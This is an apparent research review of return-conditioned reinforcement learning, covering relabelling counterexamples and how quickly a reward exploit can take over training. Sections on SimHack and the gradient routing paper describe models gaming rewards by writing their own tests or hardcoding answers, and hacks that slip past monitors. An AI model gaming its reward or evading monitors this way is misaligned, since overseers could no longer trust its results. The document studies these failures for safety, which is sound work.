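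Štrupl and colleagues then considered slightly random environments. They proved that the probability of meeting commands is continuous at deterministic environments, so it stays as close to optimal as we like if the randomness is small enough. This holds after any finite number of rounds. For the limit of endless rounds, they also assume either a restriction on the situations and commands from which episodes can start, or a unique optimal policy in the deterministic environment. The two-state example fits this result, because at p = 0.99 the loop loses only about one percentage point.

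The policy can change abruptly even when its performance doesn't. If two routes are equally good, a tiny amount of noise can determine how often the model takes each.

Performance can also jump in environments that are further from deterministic. Štrupl and colleagues give an example in which some outcomes are random and others are impossible. Giving the impossible outcomes a tiny probability changes the success rate after two rounds, and the size of that change doesn't shrink to zero as the probability does. A developer who tested the loop in a simulator could therefore get a noticeably different result in a real environment that was almost identical. If every action has some chance of leading to every state, these jumps don't occur for any finite number of rounds. But the loop can still settle on a poor policy in such environments, as it does in the two-state example.

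A regularised version of the loop adds some randomness to each new policy, for instance by choosing actions at random 5% of the time. For this version, Štrupl and colleagues could analyse what happens in nearly deterministic environments as the number of rounds goes to infinity, without needing either of the extra conditions. They regard it as a close approximation to the Online Decision Transformer, although that algorithm enforces its minimum entropy only on average.

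The counterexample and the convergence proofs both simplify the practical algorithms. They assume unlimited data, a perfect fit and a fixed mix of commands, and they leave out the buffer of old rollouts. Upside-down reinforcement learning relies on that buffer and on changing the mix of commands to steer its learning, so omitting them removes much of the reason to expect high returns from it. The 2022 paper acknowledges that practical versions have produced useful results in some random environments, and it leaves open when this happens.

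### Raising the target

Štrupl and colleagues discuss one of the missing parts, a buffer that favours high returns, and conclude that it can help or hurt. It helps if the only possible returns are 0 and 1 and training uses only segments that run to the end of an episode. In that case, the buffer fills with successes, every command becomes a command to succeed, and the loop becomes reward-weighted regression, which converges to the best policy.

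Relabelled training can make a policy worse when high returns are possible but unreliable. In the earlier choice between a certain 3 coins and a one-in-ten chance of 10, a policy that picks each option half the time averages 2 coins. A buffer that keeps only the highest returns will eventually contain only winning gambles, and the program will then command a return of 10 coins. The model then gambles every time and averages 1 coin, which is worse than choosing at random.

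Russo's *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* analyses the same risk for filters that count a rollout as a success if its return exceeds some threshold. Its example is a slot machine with 100 arms. One arm has an average reward of 0.9 with little variation. The other 99 average 0.5, with rewards that tend to fall near 0 or near 1. The old policy pulls every arm equally often.

The table shows one round of training, computed exactly, for a simplified version in which the 99 volatile arms are identical and have a spread in the middle of Russo's range. "Graded labels" means a reward of 0.7 counts as a success 70% of the time.

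| What counts as success | Chance of pulling the steady arm | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 1.0% | 0.504 |
| Graded labels | 1.8% | 0.507 |
| Reward above 0.8 | 3.0% | 0.512 |
| Reward above 0.95 | 1.7% | 0.507 |
| Reward above 0.99 | 0.2% | 0.501 |

With a threshold of 0.8, the gain is 2.6 times as large as with graded labels. The steady arm passes this threshold 92% of the time and a volatile arm only 30%, so success is much better evidence of a good choice. With a threshold of 0.99, the steady arm passes 1.5% of the time and a volatile arm 6.4%, so training favours the volatile arms and the average reward falls below its starting value.

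Russo gives an exact formula for this trade-off:

$$\frac{\text{gain with the threshold}}{\text{gain with graded labels}} = \sqrt{\frac{\tilde I}{I}} \times \text{correlation}$$

I is the action-influence for the true reward, and Ĩ is the action-influence for passing the threshold. The correlation measures how well an action's advantage in passing the threshold matches its advantage in true reward. A higher threshold can magnify the differences between actions, which raises the first factor. But if it favours the wrong actions, the correlation becomes negative, and a larger first factor then reduces true reward further.

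This is a problem for the percentile rule that Marks prefers. In the simplified slot machine, the top 5% of rewards begin at about 0.994, and one round of sampling from them cuts the steady arm's share to about 0.1%. The threshold wouldn't automatically fall after a bad round either, because the volatile arms keep producing rewards near 1. The rule limits how much more common any single rollout can become, but training can still favour luck over a better average.

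### What this means for text

Text generation looks like a good case for the method. Each step only adds the model's chosen token (a word or part of a word) to the text so far, so luck can't change what text results from the model's choices.

The score can still depend on luck. Suppose a language model grader always gives one answer 8 out of 10. It gives another answer 10 one time in five and 4 otherwise, for an average of 5.2. Only the second answer ever gets a 10, so training on answers that scored 10 would teach the model to write the worse one. Training on scores of 8 or more would favour the first answer by five to one. Grading each answer five times and averaging the scores would help further, because the second answer's average would reach 8 less than 1% of the time. Like ESPER, averaging replaces a lucky result with something closer to the expected one.

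An unreliable grader can also reproduce the two-state counterexample. For example, a model might write good answers when asked for good ones and bad answers when asked for bad ones, with equally many requests for each. If the grader mislabels one answer in ten, a tenth of the answers labelled "good" are bad. After one round of relabelling and retraining on all the answers, the model writes bad answers to a tenth of the requests for good ones, although it never did so before.

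Discarding the answers labelled "bad" is safer here. An exact round of success conditioning makes good answers more common as long as they are more likely than bad ones to pass the grader. Random grading errors of this kind slow the improvement but don't reverse it, whereas a consistent bias towards some kind of bad answer can.

Tools and other people bring chance back into the rollout. A search engine may return different pages for the same query, and a software test may pass only on some runs. Paster and colleagues list conversation among the tasks where outcomes are uncertain, either because of real randomness or because the model can't observe everything that matters. If a model guesses what a user wants and happens to be right, the conversation counts as a success, and a model trained on it may learn to guess when it should ask.

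## Where the pressure comes from: asking for more than was achieved

Some proofs show that the loop improves a policy, and others show that it can make one worse. Both can be true because they assume different commands. In *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, the command is always success. In the two-state counterexample, the program splits its commands evenly between two goals, and relabelling turns failures at one goal into examples for the other. We need to know how often the program commands a result and how often the model achieves it to predict what the loop will do.

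### Averaging and reweighting

Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, break a round of relabelled imitation into two steps. Write β(a | s, e) for the old policy's probability of action a in situation s under command e, and p(e | s) for how often the model is following that command when it reaches s. Relabelling removes the original commands, so the records show only the average behaviour across all of them:

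$$\bar\beta(a \mid s) = \sum_e p(e \mid s)\,\beta(a \mid s, e)$$

The model then learns to favour actions that led to the result named in the new label:

$$\pi(a \mid s, e) \propto \bar\beta(a \mid s)\,Q(s, a, e)$$

Here Q measures how likely result e is to follow the action. This second step has the same form as success conditioning, so it makes the average policy better at achieving e. But the average policy may be much worse at achieving e than the old policy was under that command, and the second step may not make up the difference.

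In an example with a single choice and two equally common commands, Eysenbach and colleagues find that one round lowers the return by about 13%. They also prove that repeated rounds can keep making a policy worse at some command. They assume unlimited data and a perfect fit, so a larger network or dataset wouldn't solve the problem.

Averaging does harm when commands call for different actions in the same situation, which is common at the start of a task. In the two-room game, for example, the agent starts in room one whether the command is for 3 coins or 5, but the two commands require different doors. When commands lead the agent into different situations, there is nothing to average, and when they call for similar actions, pooling their rollouts gives the model more examples of both.

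### A correction and its tests

Eysenbach and colleagues remove the averaging by training a second network, π_N, to predict the recorded actions without seeing any command. The corrected policy is

$$\tilde\pi(a \mid s, e) \propto \beta(a \mid s, e)\,\frac{\pi(a \mid s, e)}{\pi_N(a \mid s)}$$

The ratio measures how much more common an action is among rollouts that achieved e than among all rollouts. Multiplying the old policy for command e by this ratio improves that policy directly. A program chooses an action by sampling several from the old policy and picking one with probability proportional to its ratio.

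The proof that this works also requires a restriction on relabelling. A rollout can become an example for a new command only if its probability under that command is within a fraction ε of its probability under the original one. The final policy is then within

$$\frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

of the best possible return, on a scale from 0 to 1, where γ is the weight that each further step into the future keeps. With γ = 0.99, this bound says nothing unless ε is below about one in 20,000, which would rule out most relabelling. Eysenbach and colleagues left the restriction out of their main experiments, so those experiments test the correction without its guarantee. When they added the restriction on one navigation task, performance didn't fall, even though the program discarded many examples.

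They first tested the correction on a problem with three actions and three commands. The uncorrected loop found the best policy for one command, but its policies for the other two ended up worse than they started. The corrected loop found the best policy for all three. In a small grid world, the program commanded one goal nine times as often as the other. The corrected loop learned to reach both goals efficiently. The uncorrected loop did so only for the common goal, because the average behaviour was biased towards it.

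Eysenbach and colleagues then compared the two methods on the original benchmark for goal-conditioned supervised learning. On the standard tasks, the median improvement from the correction was only 3%. It rose to 62% when the range of goals was more lopsided, and to 149% when the data contained mostly poor actions. That last test used fixed data, so it shows the harm from lopsided averaging rather than the effect of collecting new rollouts. They suspect that the standard benchmarks are accidentally easy because their actions and goals are fairly evenly spread.

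### How often the program asks for success

A simplified calculation, which is not a published result, illustrates when the loop favours success. Suppose each rollout consists of one action and earns a return of 0 or 1. Suppose also that the model fits unlimited data exactly, trains only on the latest rollouts, and receives the same mix of commands every round.

Let m(a) be the share of all rollouts in which the model takes action a, whatever the command. Let p(a) be that action's success rate, P the average success rate, and c the share of rollouts with a command to reach 1. After relabelling, a command of 1 produces action a with probability m(a)p(a)/P, and a command of 0 produces it with probability m(a)(1 − p(a))/(1 − P). The program issues the two commands in shares c and 1 − c, so the new overall mix is

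$$m'(a) = m(a)\left[c\,\frac{p(a)}{P} + (1-c)\,\frac{1-p(a)}{1-P}\right]$$

We can rearrange this as

$$m'(a) = m(a)\left[1 + \frac{(c-P)\,(p(a)-P)}{P(1-P)}\right]$$

If the program conditions the model on success more often than the model succeeds (c > P), actions with an above-average success rate become more common, so the loop selects for success. If c equals P, the mix of actions never changes, and if c is below P, the loop selects for failure.

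The change in the average success rate is

$$P' - P = (c-P)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}_m[p]}{P(1-P)}$$

where the variance measures how much the success rates of the model's actions differ. The fraction is never greater than 1, so P moves towards c without overshooting. It stops when it reaches c or when the model always takes its best or worst action.

Suppose there are two actions, with success rates of 0.2 and 0.8, and the model starts by choosing each half the time. If half of the commands are for a return of 1 and half for 0, then after the first round the model chooses the better action 80% of the time when the command is 1, which gives a success rate of 0.68 on those commands. It chooses the worse action 80% of the time when the command is 0, so the two actions are still equally common overall and every later round gives 0.68 again. If all the commands are for a return of 1, this is success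 conditioning, and the success rate rises from 0.68 to 0.765 and then 0.791, approaching 0.8.

The table shows where the loop eventually ends up for different values of c.

| Commands asking for 1 | Overall success rate | Success rate when commanded to reach 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 47% |
| 50% | 50% | 68% |
| 70% | 70% | 77% |
| 80% or more | 80% | 80% |

In the first row, one round raised the model's success rate on a command to succeed to 68%. The later rounds filled the data with the worse action, and the model ended up doing worse on that command than it would by choosing at random.

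The second row is the two-state counterexample with p = 0.8. That loop stalled because the program commanded each state half the time and the model already reached each state half the time. If the program had commanded state 1 every time, the model would have learned to reach it as reliably as the environment allows.

It would also have stopped following commands to reach state 0, because the action that usually leads there would have disappeared from the data. Similarly, the Online Decision Transformer became less sensitive to commands as it trained on the hopper. *Online Decision Transformer* explains that, once training settles, the loop trains the policies for all the returns it achieves to match the single policy it uses for exploration. Eysenbach and colleagues' correction avoids this trade-off in the one-step example. With commands divided evenly, it produces the same sequence of 0.68,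 0.765 and 0.791 for the command to reach 1, and becomes equally good at reaching 0.

In a deterministic environment, one round is enough if the data contain a success, and the share c affects only how often the program uses the commanded policy.

### More than two returns

With more possible returns, the same reasoning gives

$$m'(a) = m(a)\sum_g P(g \mid a)\,\frac{c(g)}{P(g)}$$

where c(g) is the share of commands that ask for return g, P(g) is the share of rollouts that achieve it, and P(g | a) is the chance that action a leads to it. An action spreads if it tends to lead to returns that the program requests more often than the model achieves them.

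The formula suggests a way to relabel without selecting for reward. If the program picks each command at random from the returns the model has just achieved, c(g) equals P(g) and the overall mix of actions stays the same on average. This is exact for one-step tasks and also holds for longer deterministic tasks if the model remembers its earlier actions, but it can fail in tasks with chance events. The model still learns which actions lead to which returns, so a user can command a high return later.

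Selecting for a return doesn't necessarily improve the policy. In the earlier choice between a certain 3 coins and a one-in-ten chance of 10, always commanding 10 lowers the average from 2 coins to 1. Always commanding 3 would raise it to 3, because after one round the model would take the certain coins every time. The model initially earns exactly 3 coins in half of its rollouts and 10 coins in one out of twenty, so in both cases the return is commanded more often than the model achieves it.

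This explains why a buffer ranked by return helped in one of Štrupl and colleagues' examples and hurt in the other. The ranking makes the loop select strongly for high returns, whether or not better play produces them.

### Training only on commands that were met

Štrupl and colleagues describe another way to remove the averaging. If the program trains only on rollouts that ran to the end of the episode and met their original command, the update becomes

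$$\pi_{n+1}(a \mid s, h, g) \propto \pi_n(a \mid s, h, g)\,Q^{\pi_n}(s, h, g, a)$$

where h is the number of steps left and Q is the chance of meeting the command after the action. This is reward-weighted regression, which converges to an optimal policy. A failed attempt at one command can no longer serve as an example of another, so the labels don't change.

In the example with success rates of 0.2 and 0.8, suppose the program issues 500 commands to reach 1 in each round. At first, 250 succeed, 200 through the better action and 50 through the worse one, so the model then takes the better action 80% of the time. In the next round, 340 succeed, 320 of them through the better action, which raises its share to 94%. The success rate rises as it would if every command were to reach 1, even if the program also issues 500 commands to reach 0 in each round.

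The program discards a lot of data because it drops every rollout that misses its command. If there were a hundred equally likely returns, an untrained model would meet its command about once in a hundred attempts, and the other 99 rollouts would be discarded. Štrupl and colleagues therefore expect this version to learn more slowly. Ordinary relabelling avoids the waste, but only by letting rollouts aimed at one result influence the policy for another.

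Eysenbach and colleagues studied a related choice, in which they discarded some results by labelling them as failures at every task. This made the policies worse in a small experiment with little data, because too few examples remained, but improved them when there was more data.

### Asking for more in practice

A robotics experiment separates the effect of asking for more from the effect of retraining on the results. In *Learning Quality-Controllable Robot Policies with Iterative Hindsight Relabeling*, Kang, Shin and colleagues (2026) trained robot policies on successful demonstrations, each given one of four quality labels. When the quality was speed, the fastest quarter of the demonstrations got the top label. In each round, the researchers requested the top label from the policy and added the successful rollouts to the demonstrations. They then recalculated the labels for the whole dataset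 and trained a new policy from scratch.

The top label always covers about a quarter of the dataset, and the policy is conditioned on that label for every new rollout. As better rollouts are added, the label corresponds to higher quality, so the target rises without anybody choosing a new one. On a simulated task called Square, the first policy took about 194 steps when conditioned on the top speed. The final policy took about 120 and succeeded 82% of the time.

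Kang and colleagues tested whether repeated sampling could explain such gains. They collected 1,800 rollouts from the first policy without retraining it and compared them with 1,800 rollouts from six successive policies, all asked for the top label. None of the first policy's successful rollouts was as smooth as the median rollout from the last policy, so asking for the top label wasn't enough without retraining. When a policy was instead retrained without labels, by cloning its accumulated successes, it got better at completing tasks but not at doing them fast or smoothly.

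The robots also kept responding to lower labels, unlike the Online Decision Transformer on the hopper. A likely reason is that the original demonstrations stayed in the dataset, so the model still had examples of slower movements. But this loop discards failures, so it isn't pure relabelling. When Kang and colleagues kept the failures as examples of low quality, performance got worse.

The Online Decision Transformer offers weaker evidence that higher commands produce more improvement. Its tests on the hopper set the exploration command to a percentile of the returns in the buffer, and higher percentiles led to better final performance. However, the runs with lower percentiles also collected less data, because poor hopper episodes end sooner.

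Some methods condition the policy on better actions instead of a higher total return. *ROVE* (2026), a paper on humanoid robots, uses a critic to estimate how much better each short sequence of actions is than a reference policy's usual behaviour. It labels the top 30% as positive and trains a policy that takes the label as input. If the critic is accurate, this label should be less vulnerable to lucky rollouts than one based on a single return.

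A user can also strengthen the preference without another round of training. *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator* (2025) multiplies each action's probability under plain imitation by its chance of reaching the goal raised to a power w. Ordinary goal-conditioned imitation uses w = 1. In the two-action example, w = 3 gives a success rate of 0.791, the same as three rounds in which every command asks for a 1. In longer tasks the two methods aren't equivalent, because more rounds also improve the model's later actions, which changes the value of its earlier ones.

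A command can also be so high that the network has to extrapolate. Yan and colleagues prove, under some assumptions, that for commands above the best recorded return, the chance of achieving the command falls roughly with the square of the command, or faster. From this and Brandfonbrener and colleagues' bound, they conclude that very high commands reduce the achieved return. That inference is questionable, since a weaker guarantee doesn't imply worse performance. The loop's small gains in their experiments with random starting data are better evidence for the conclusion.

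### Why the reward has to come from outside

As Korbak pointed out, the updates cancel out on average if the model also simulates the environment and the rewards. The proof is short. Let p_θ(τ) be the probability that a model with weights θ generates a complete rollout τ, including the actions, their consequences and the rewards. If the model trains on its own samples, the average update is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau)\right] = \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(\tau)}{p_\theta(\tau)} = \nabla_\theta \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau) = 0$$

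because the probabilities always add up to 1. If the model believes that the worse action succeeds 60% of the time, its imagined rollouts will agree, and training on them won't correct the belief. In the real loop, the environment determines the results, and relabelling records what it did. The model therefore learns something new even when the commands match the achieved returns and its overall behaviour doesn't change.

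The cancellation applies when the model trains on all of its samples. If a program keeps only the samples that the model scores highly, training can change the model, but towards the actions that its own estimates favour. Suppose the model chooses equally between two actions and estimates that they succeed 60% and 30% of the time, when the true rates are 20% and 80%. After one exact round of training on imagined successes, it chooses the worse action two thirds of the time. Its estimate of its own success rate rises from 45% to 50%, while the true rate falls from 50% to 40%. Self-scoring can help a model that scores actions better than it chooses them, but nothing in this loop corrects the wrong estimates.

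*An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) describes how a language model training on its own answers gains outside information when an independent correctness check selects which ones it learns from. If the same network writes and grades the answers, training can also raise the measured reward by making the grader more lenient. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) found that simple training of this kind lowered a model's score on the instruction-following test IFEval by about 19 points in 400 steps, to well below its starting level.

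## How quickly a newly found exploit takes over

An outside reward can correct a model's wrong estimates, but the reward may also have faults. Suppose one rollout earns an enormous return through a fault the designers missed. Marks and a commenter disagreed about what the loop would do next in the 2022 discussion under *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*.

### The disagreement

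Marks expected a new behaviour to spread slowly enough for people to intervene. The commenter thought one example could be enough for it to take over, because a return-conditioned model learns how its environment works. If an experimenter moves the food in a T-shaped maze, a mouse acting from habit keeps going to the old place for a while, but a mouse with a mental map can go to the new place on its next run. The commenter expected larger models to behave more like the mouse with the map.

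Marks replied with an example. A model has a memory of 10,000 episodes and has to aim for the top 5% of returns. One episode contains an exploit that beats everything else. Of the 500 episodes in the top 5%, the other 499 are ordinary, so a model that always used the exploit would predict them very badly. If the model raised the exploit's probability from 1 in 500 to one half, its usual prediction loss would fall by about 5.5 on the exploit episode and rise by about 345 in total on the others.

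The commenter objected that the model has no exact record of past returns. Suppose returns have followed a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, which puts the 95th percentile at about 125. Then one episode earns 10,000. A sensible learner should now lower its confidence in its whole estimate of which returns are possible, and might put the 95th percentile closer to 10,000 than to 125. If it aimed for that new estimate, its behaviour would change at once.

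Marks answered that the commenter had a different algorithm in mind. The Online Decision Transformer keeps a buffer of past episodes, and in Marks's proposal a program calculates the target from that buffer. Marks is right that one outlier in 10,000 episodes barely moves the 95th percentile, so the exploit shouldn't take over in the first round, but it could still spread quickly in later rounds.

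### Four rounds to take over

Neither of them calculated what happens next. Let's keep Marks's example and assume that the model fits its data exactly, that it always gets the top-5% command, and that each round replaces the old episodes with 10,000 new ones.

After the first round of training, the model uses the exploit in 0.2% of episodes, so the next 10,000 contain about 20 exploits, which make up 4% of the top 500. The batch after that contains about 400, or 80% of the top 500. The next batch contains about 8,000, more than enough to fill the top 500, and from then on the model uses the exploit every time.

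The exploit becomes twenty times as common each round, the most a top-5% rule allows. It would take over in two rounds under a top-1% rule and in six under a top-20% rule. Even an exploit that worked only one time in ten would spread, with the share of episodes attempting it doubling each round.

Replacing the data in large batches actually slows the spread. The Online Decision Transformer adds one episode at a time and removes the oldest. If the top 500 contain k exploits and the model fits the buffer exactly after every episode, the next episode uses the exploit with probability k/500. The expected number of episodes before the exploit takes over is then

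$$500\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{499}\right) \approx 3{,}400$$

compared with 30,000 when the program replaces whole batches. A real network could be slower, because it gets few updates on a rare example, or faster, because it might generalise from that example in the way the commenter describes.

### A fixed share of human data

Marks's idea of keeping a fixed share of the training data human changes the calculation. Write h for that share, q for the fraction of episodes that count as top episodes, and x for the exploit's share of the model's behaviour under the high command. If no human used the exploit, then

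$$x_{\text{next}} = \min\left(1,\; \frac{1-h}{q}\,x\right)$$

The table shows the exploit's share after each round under a top-5% rule, starting from one exploit in 10,000 episodes.

| Human share | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Rounds until 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 4% | 80% | 100% | 4 |
| 50% | 0.2% | 2% | 20% | 100% | 4 |
| 80% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 3.2% | 13% | 6 |
| 90% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 10 |
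| 95% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% | Never |

Keeping half of the data human doesn't delay the takeover by even one round, although it makes round three much less bad. The exploit stops growing only when the human share reaches 95%, and above that it becomes rarer each round. These results are averages, and luck matters when exploits are few. With 90% human data, an exploit that appears once has about a one in five chance of dying out.

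A human share this large would also stop good discoveries, because the formula applies to any new behaviour that reaches the top 5%, whether it is an exploit or just better play.

Research on generative models that train on their own selected outputs supports part of Marks's idea. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves that retraining only on selected outputs moves a model towards the outputs with the highest reward. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports that mixing in real data keeps the model from drifting too far from that data, although an exponentially weighted average of the reward still rises. In Marks's loop, a high return command can remove this protection by selecting only the model's own episodes from the mixture.

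A designer could avoid this by ranking the two sources separately and using the best 5% of the human episodes and the best 5% of the model's episodes as examples of high returns. With equal amounts of each, the exploit could make up at most half of the model's behaviour under the high command, though that is still a lot of cheating.

### Fixed targets and outliers

A fixed target gives better protection against an exploit that overshoots it. Suppose the program always commands a return of 125. It labels the exploit episode with 10,000, so a model that fits its data exactly won't imitate that episode when commanded to earn 125.

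The commenter could be right about how fast the model learns but wrong about how it then behaves. A capable model might learn from one episode exactly how to earn 10,000, yet keep playing normally because nobody has commanded a return of 10,000. Protection then depends entirely on the command, and anyone who later enters a much higher number might get the exploit.

The percentile rule gives some of the same protection if the program commands the 95th percentile itself, as Marks's post describes, rather than the whole top 5%, as in the example in the comments. If the program commands exactly 125, an exploit worth 10,000 doesn't become more common. But if exploits ever exceed 5% of the episodes, perhaps because the network confuses nearby returns, the 95th percentile jumps to 10,000 and the model switches completely to the exploit in one round.

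A fixed target can also be so high that only an exploit can meet it. That exploit would then take over as quickly as the single red-blue rollout did in the two-room game. The Online Decision Transformer risks this by setting its exploration command at twice the expert return. Hubinger and colleagues warn that a user who asks for a reward far above any the model has seen may ask for far more capability than intended. They think this makes decision transformers more dangerous than ordinary reinforcement learning when the user is careless.

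In upside-down reinforcement learning, a single outlier can shift the commands, because the program bases them on the average and standard deviation of its best episodes' returns. Suppose that on LunarLander, 99 of the best 100 episodes earned about 140 and one earned 10,000. The average rises to about 240 and the standard deviation to about 980, so the next commands fall between 240 and 1,220, which is more than any ordinary episode has earned. The network has to extrapolate, and it might well imitate the exploit. The buffer ranks episodes by return, so it wouldn't discard the exploit.

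This is close to what the commenter predicted, except that the error in handling the outlier occurs in the program rather than in the model. Marks also accepted that a sudden switch could easily happen under the rule that favours higher returns exponentially.

### Hitting a modest target exactly

The commenter also worried that an agent might seize control of its environment to hit a modest target exactly. Marks replied that the model only imitates episodes that earned the target, which holds for a single round. In the earlier example, where a hack reached 100 points ten times as reliably as the ordinary method, one round raised the hack's share from 1% to 10%. If the program keeps commanding 100 points and replaces the data each round, the odds in favour of the hack grow tenfold each time, so its share rises from 10% to 53%, then 92%, then 99%. This doesn't require any planning by the model.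 The loop has become success conditioning, where success means scoring exactly 100 points, so it favours whichever method does that most reliably.

A fixed target return protects against exploits that always earn more than the target, but not against those the agent can stop at the right moment. An agent that can exploit a fault for only part of an episode may be able to earn almost any return, including the target. It would still have to hit the target this way by chance at least once.

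### How the exploit gets into the data

An exploit can enter the data through random sampling, which the entropy floor maintains, or through the model's errors in imitating people. Marks expects the errors to matter more once the model plays competently, but the commenter doubted that either resembles human exploration. People test particular ideas over many steps, while a model making random errors is more like a person whose hands shake. Large models might learn to explore from human records, but a very high command probably has the opposite effect, since it conditions the model to act like an expert who already knows what to do.

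If exploration is mostly random, complex exploits turn up far less often than simple ones. An exploit that needs one unusual move with a probability of 1% will turn up about once in a hundred episodes, while one that needs five such independent moves will turn up about once in ten billion. But if each move raises the return a little, the loop can make the moves common one at a time.

The commenter pointed out that someone could tell a model with language skills about an exploit, such as a hidden room in the Atari game Adventure or the Log4j software vulnerability. The model might also work one out from related data. All the calculations above start from a single accidental discovery, so they would be too optimistic for a model that already knew several exploits and could recognise where they applied.

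### The experiments Marks proposed

Marks proposed several experiments to measure how quickly bad behaviour appears, and whether it appears gradually or all at once. Each would compare the loop with other reinforcement learning methods and with fine-tuning under a KL penalty. Marks was most interested in the percentile rule.

One experiment uses gridworlds, simple environments made of squares, with demonstrations of people doing the task properly. In one gridworld, an agent that should be watering tomatoes can get reward by putting a bucket on its head. Researchers would check that the model behaves well before the loop starts, then record when it first uses the bucket. They would also record whether it wears the bucket for only part of an episode at first or immediately wears it for whole episodes.

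In another case, a model is trained to write summaries that score well on a reward model that is no longer updated with human feedback. An earlier summarisation study found that training too hard against such a reward model produced summaries that people disliked. Marks expects the exponential rule to have much the same problem as KL-penalised training, but thinks the percentile rule might behave differently because it optimises less aggressively for reward.

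A further test would be whether the model finds a bug in the Atari game Qbert that gives unlimited points. This would help show whether the loop is worse at finding strategies that require many simultaneous changes. Another commenter suggested adding artificial exploits to NetHack, a complex dungeon game that AI systems still played far from optimally.

The first round after discovery would be especially informative. In Marks's example, the exploit should appear in about 0.2% of episodes, but if the commenter's argument is right, it should appear in nearly all of them. Nobody seems to have published results from these experiments with a return-conditioned loop.

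The closest evidence comes from ordinary reinforcement learning. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 runs that trained small language models on programming problems with GRPO. In most setups, a model could get full reward by writing its own function to test its code instead of solving the problem. They measured when hacks first appeared in at least half of the rollouts.

Models that hacked more often before training didn't always reach that point sooner, and some that rarely hacked at first quickly began to hack much more. The timing also varied between repeated runs of the same setup. So a low starting rate is only weak evidence that hacking will stay rare, as the arithmetic above suggests. But GRPO uses neither relabelling nor a requested return, so we can't tell from these runs whether a return-conditioned model would switch after one example.

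Generating more rollouts per problem could make an exploit take over sooner. Deng and colleagues suggest that this gives a rare hack more chances to appear during training. For example, if a model hacks once in a thousand attempts, a group of 16 rollouts contains at least one hack 1.6% of the time, and a group of 64 does about 6% of the time.

Hacking also took over earlier when training began with the easier problems. Here a hack earned the same reward as a correct solution, so its advantage was greatest on problems the model couldn't solve. Deng and colleagues think leaving the hard problems until later may have meant that hacks faced little competition from correct solutions. Marks's example assumes a stronger exploit that earns more reward than any honest work.

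Hacks on one problem could also encourage hacks on others. Deng and colleagues built a simulator that estimates this effect, and in the three problems it ranked as most influential, the models had hardcoded answers or taken similar shortcuts. Marks's arithmetic treats the exploit as one behaviour in one task, so it does not account for this kind of spread.

### Whether people could intervene in time

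The runs in *SimHack* averaged about 59,000 rollouts each. At the pace of Marks's example, an exploit could go from appearing in one episode to taking over completely in half a run of that length, or in a small fraction of it if the buffer updated continuously. People would have to monitor for exploits during training to catch one before it took over.

Random checks might find an exploit too late. In the example without human data, a reviewer who reads 100 random episodes from each batch has an 18% chance of seeing the exploit when there are 20 in the batch. When there are 400, the chance is 98%, but the next batch will be 80% exploits unless the reviewer acts immediately. Reading the episodes with the highest returns would work much better, because an exploit that beats everything else is at the top of the list from the start.

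Once people recognise the exploit, they can give it a low reward. Relabelling then turns it into an example of how to get a low return, so commanding a high return no longer selects it. People can also change the training plan in advance. Deng and colleagues used their simulator to choose four new orderings of the programming problems. In real training runs, these orderings delayed the takeover by an average of 97% compared with four ordinary ones.

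An automatic monitor would have to remove about 95% of exploits from the data to stop the twentyfold growth per round in Marks's example. If it removed nine out of ten, the exploit would still grow about twofold per round and take over. The exploits it missed would be the ones that spread, so its success rate would probably fall over time.

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) found a similar problem in ordinary reinforcement learning. Penalising or filtering out the hacks a monitor caught nearly eliminated detectable hacking, but rates of hacking that the monitor couldn't detect stayed high. The paper's own method lets the model learn to hack in one part of the network, then removes that part before deployment. This reduced hacking more than any other method tested.

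## What language models trained on their own scored outputs have shown

Researchers have run similar loops on language models since 2022, with a program or another model scoring each output. Some of these loops add the score to the prompt as a label, which makes the model return-conditioned. Others only discard low-scoring outputs. Most experiments on reward hacking used loops that only filter, or a single round of fine-tuning, so they apply to return conditioning only by analogy.

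### Reward labels in the prompt

Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, turned the idea behind the Decision Transformer into a training loop for text. One of their aims was to make GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, write less toxic text. The reward came from Perspective, a Google service that scores how rude or disrespectful a comment is. The loop works as follows:

1. GPT-2 continues each of 85,000 prompts. Perspective scores the continuations, and the program stores them in a pool.
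2. The program sorts the pool by score and divides it into five equal groups. Each group has its own label, a special token that goes in front of the prompt.
3. The model trains to predict the texts in every group from their prompts and labels. A penalty discourages it from moving far from the original GPT-2.
4. The program puts the top label in front of every prompt, and the model writes new continuations. These join the pool, and the program returns to step 2.

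This is hindsight relabelling, because the model writes every new text under the top label, but each is stored under the label that matches its score. The labels are relative, so the standard for the top one rises as the pool improves, as it did for Kang and colleagues' robots. The loop selects for high scores because the program always requests the top label, which only a fifth of the pool has.

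Lu and colleagues compared Quark with PPO, using a KL penalty for both. They generated 25 continuations of each test prompt and counted how often at least one was toxic. They also measured perplexity, which is lower when a larger version of GPT-2 gives the text a higher probability, and which suggests fluent writing when it is low.

| | GPT-2 | PPO | Quark |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one toxic text in 25 | 52% | 4.4% | 3.5% |
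| Same, on story prompts | 61% | 4.8% | 1.8% |
| Perplexity | 11.3 | 14.3 | 12.5 |
| Perplexity on story prompts | 13.0 | 15.5 | 14.5 |

Human judges saw less difference in toxicity. On prompts like those used in training, they rated Quark's text less toxic than PPO's in 12% of pairs and PPO's less toxic in another 12%. On story prompts, which the model had not trained on, they rated Quark's text less toxic in 15% of pairs and PPO's in 8%. Quark gave negative prompts a positive continuation 47% of the time, slightly more often than PPO (43%).

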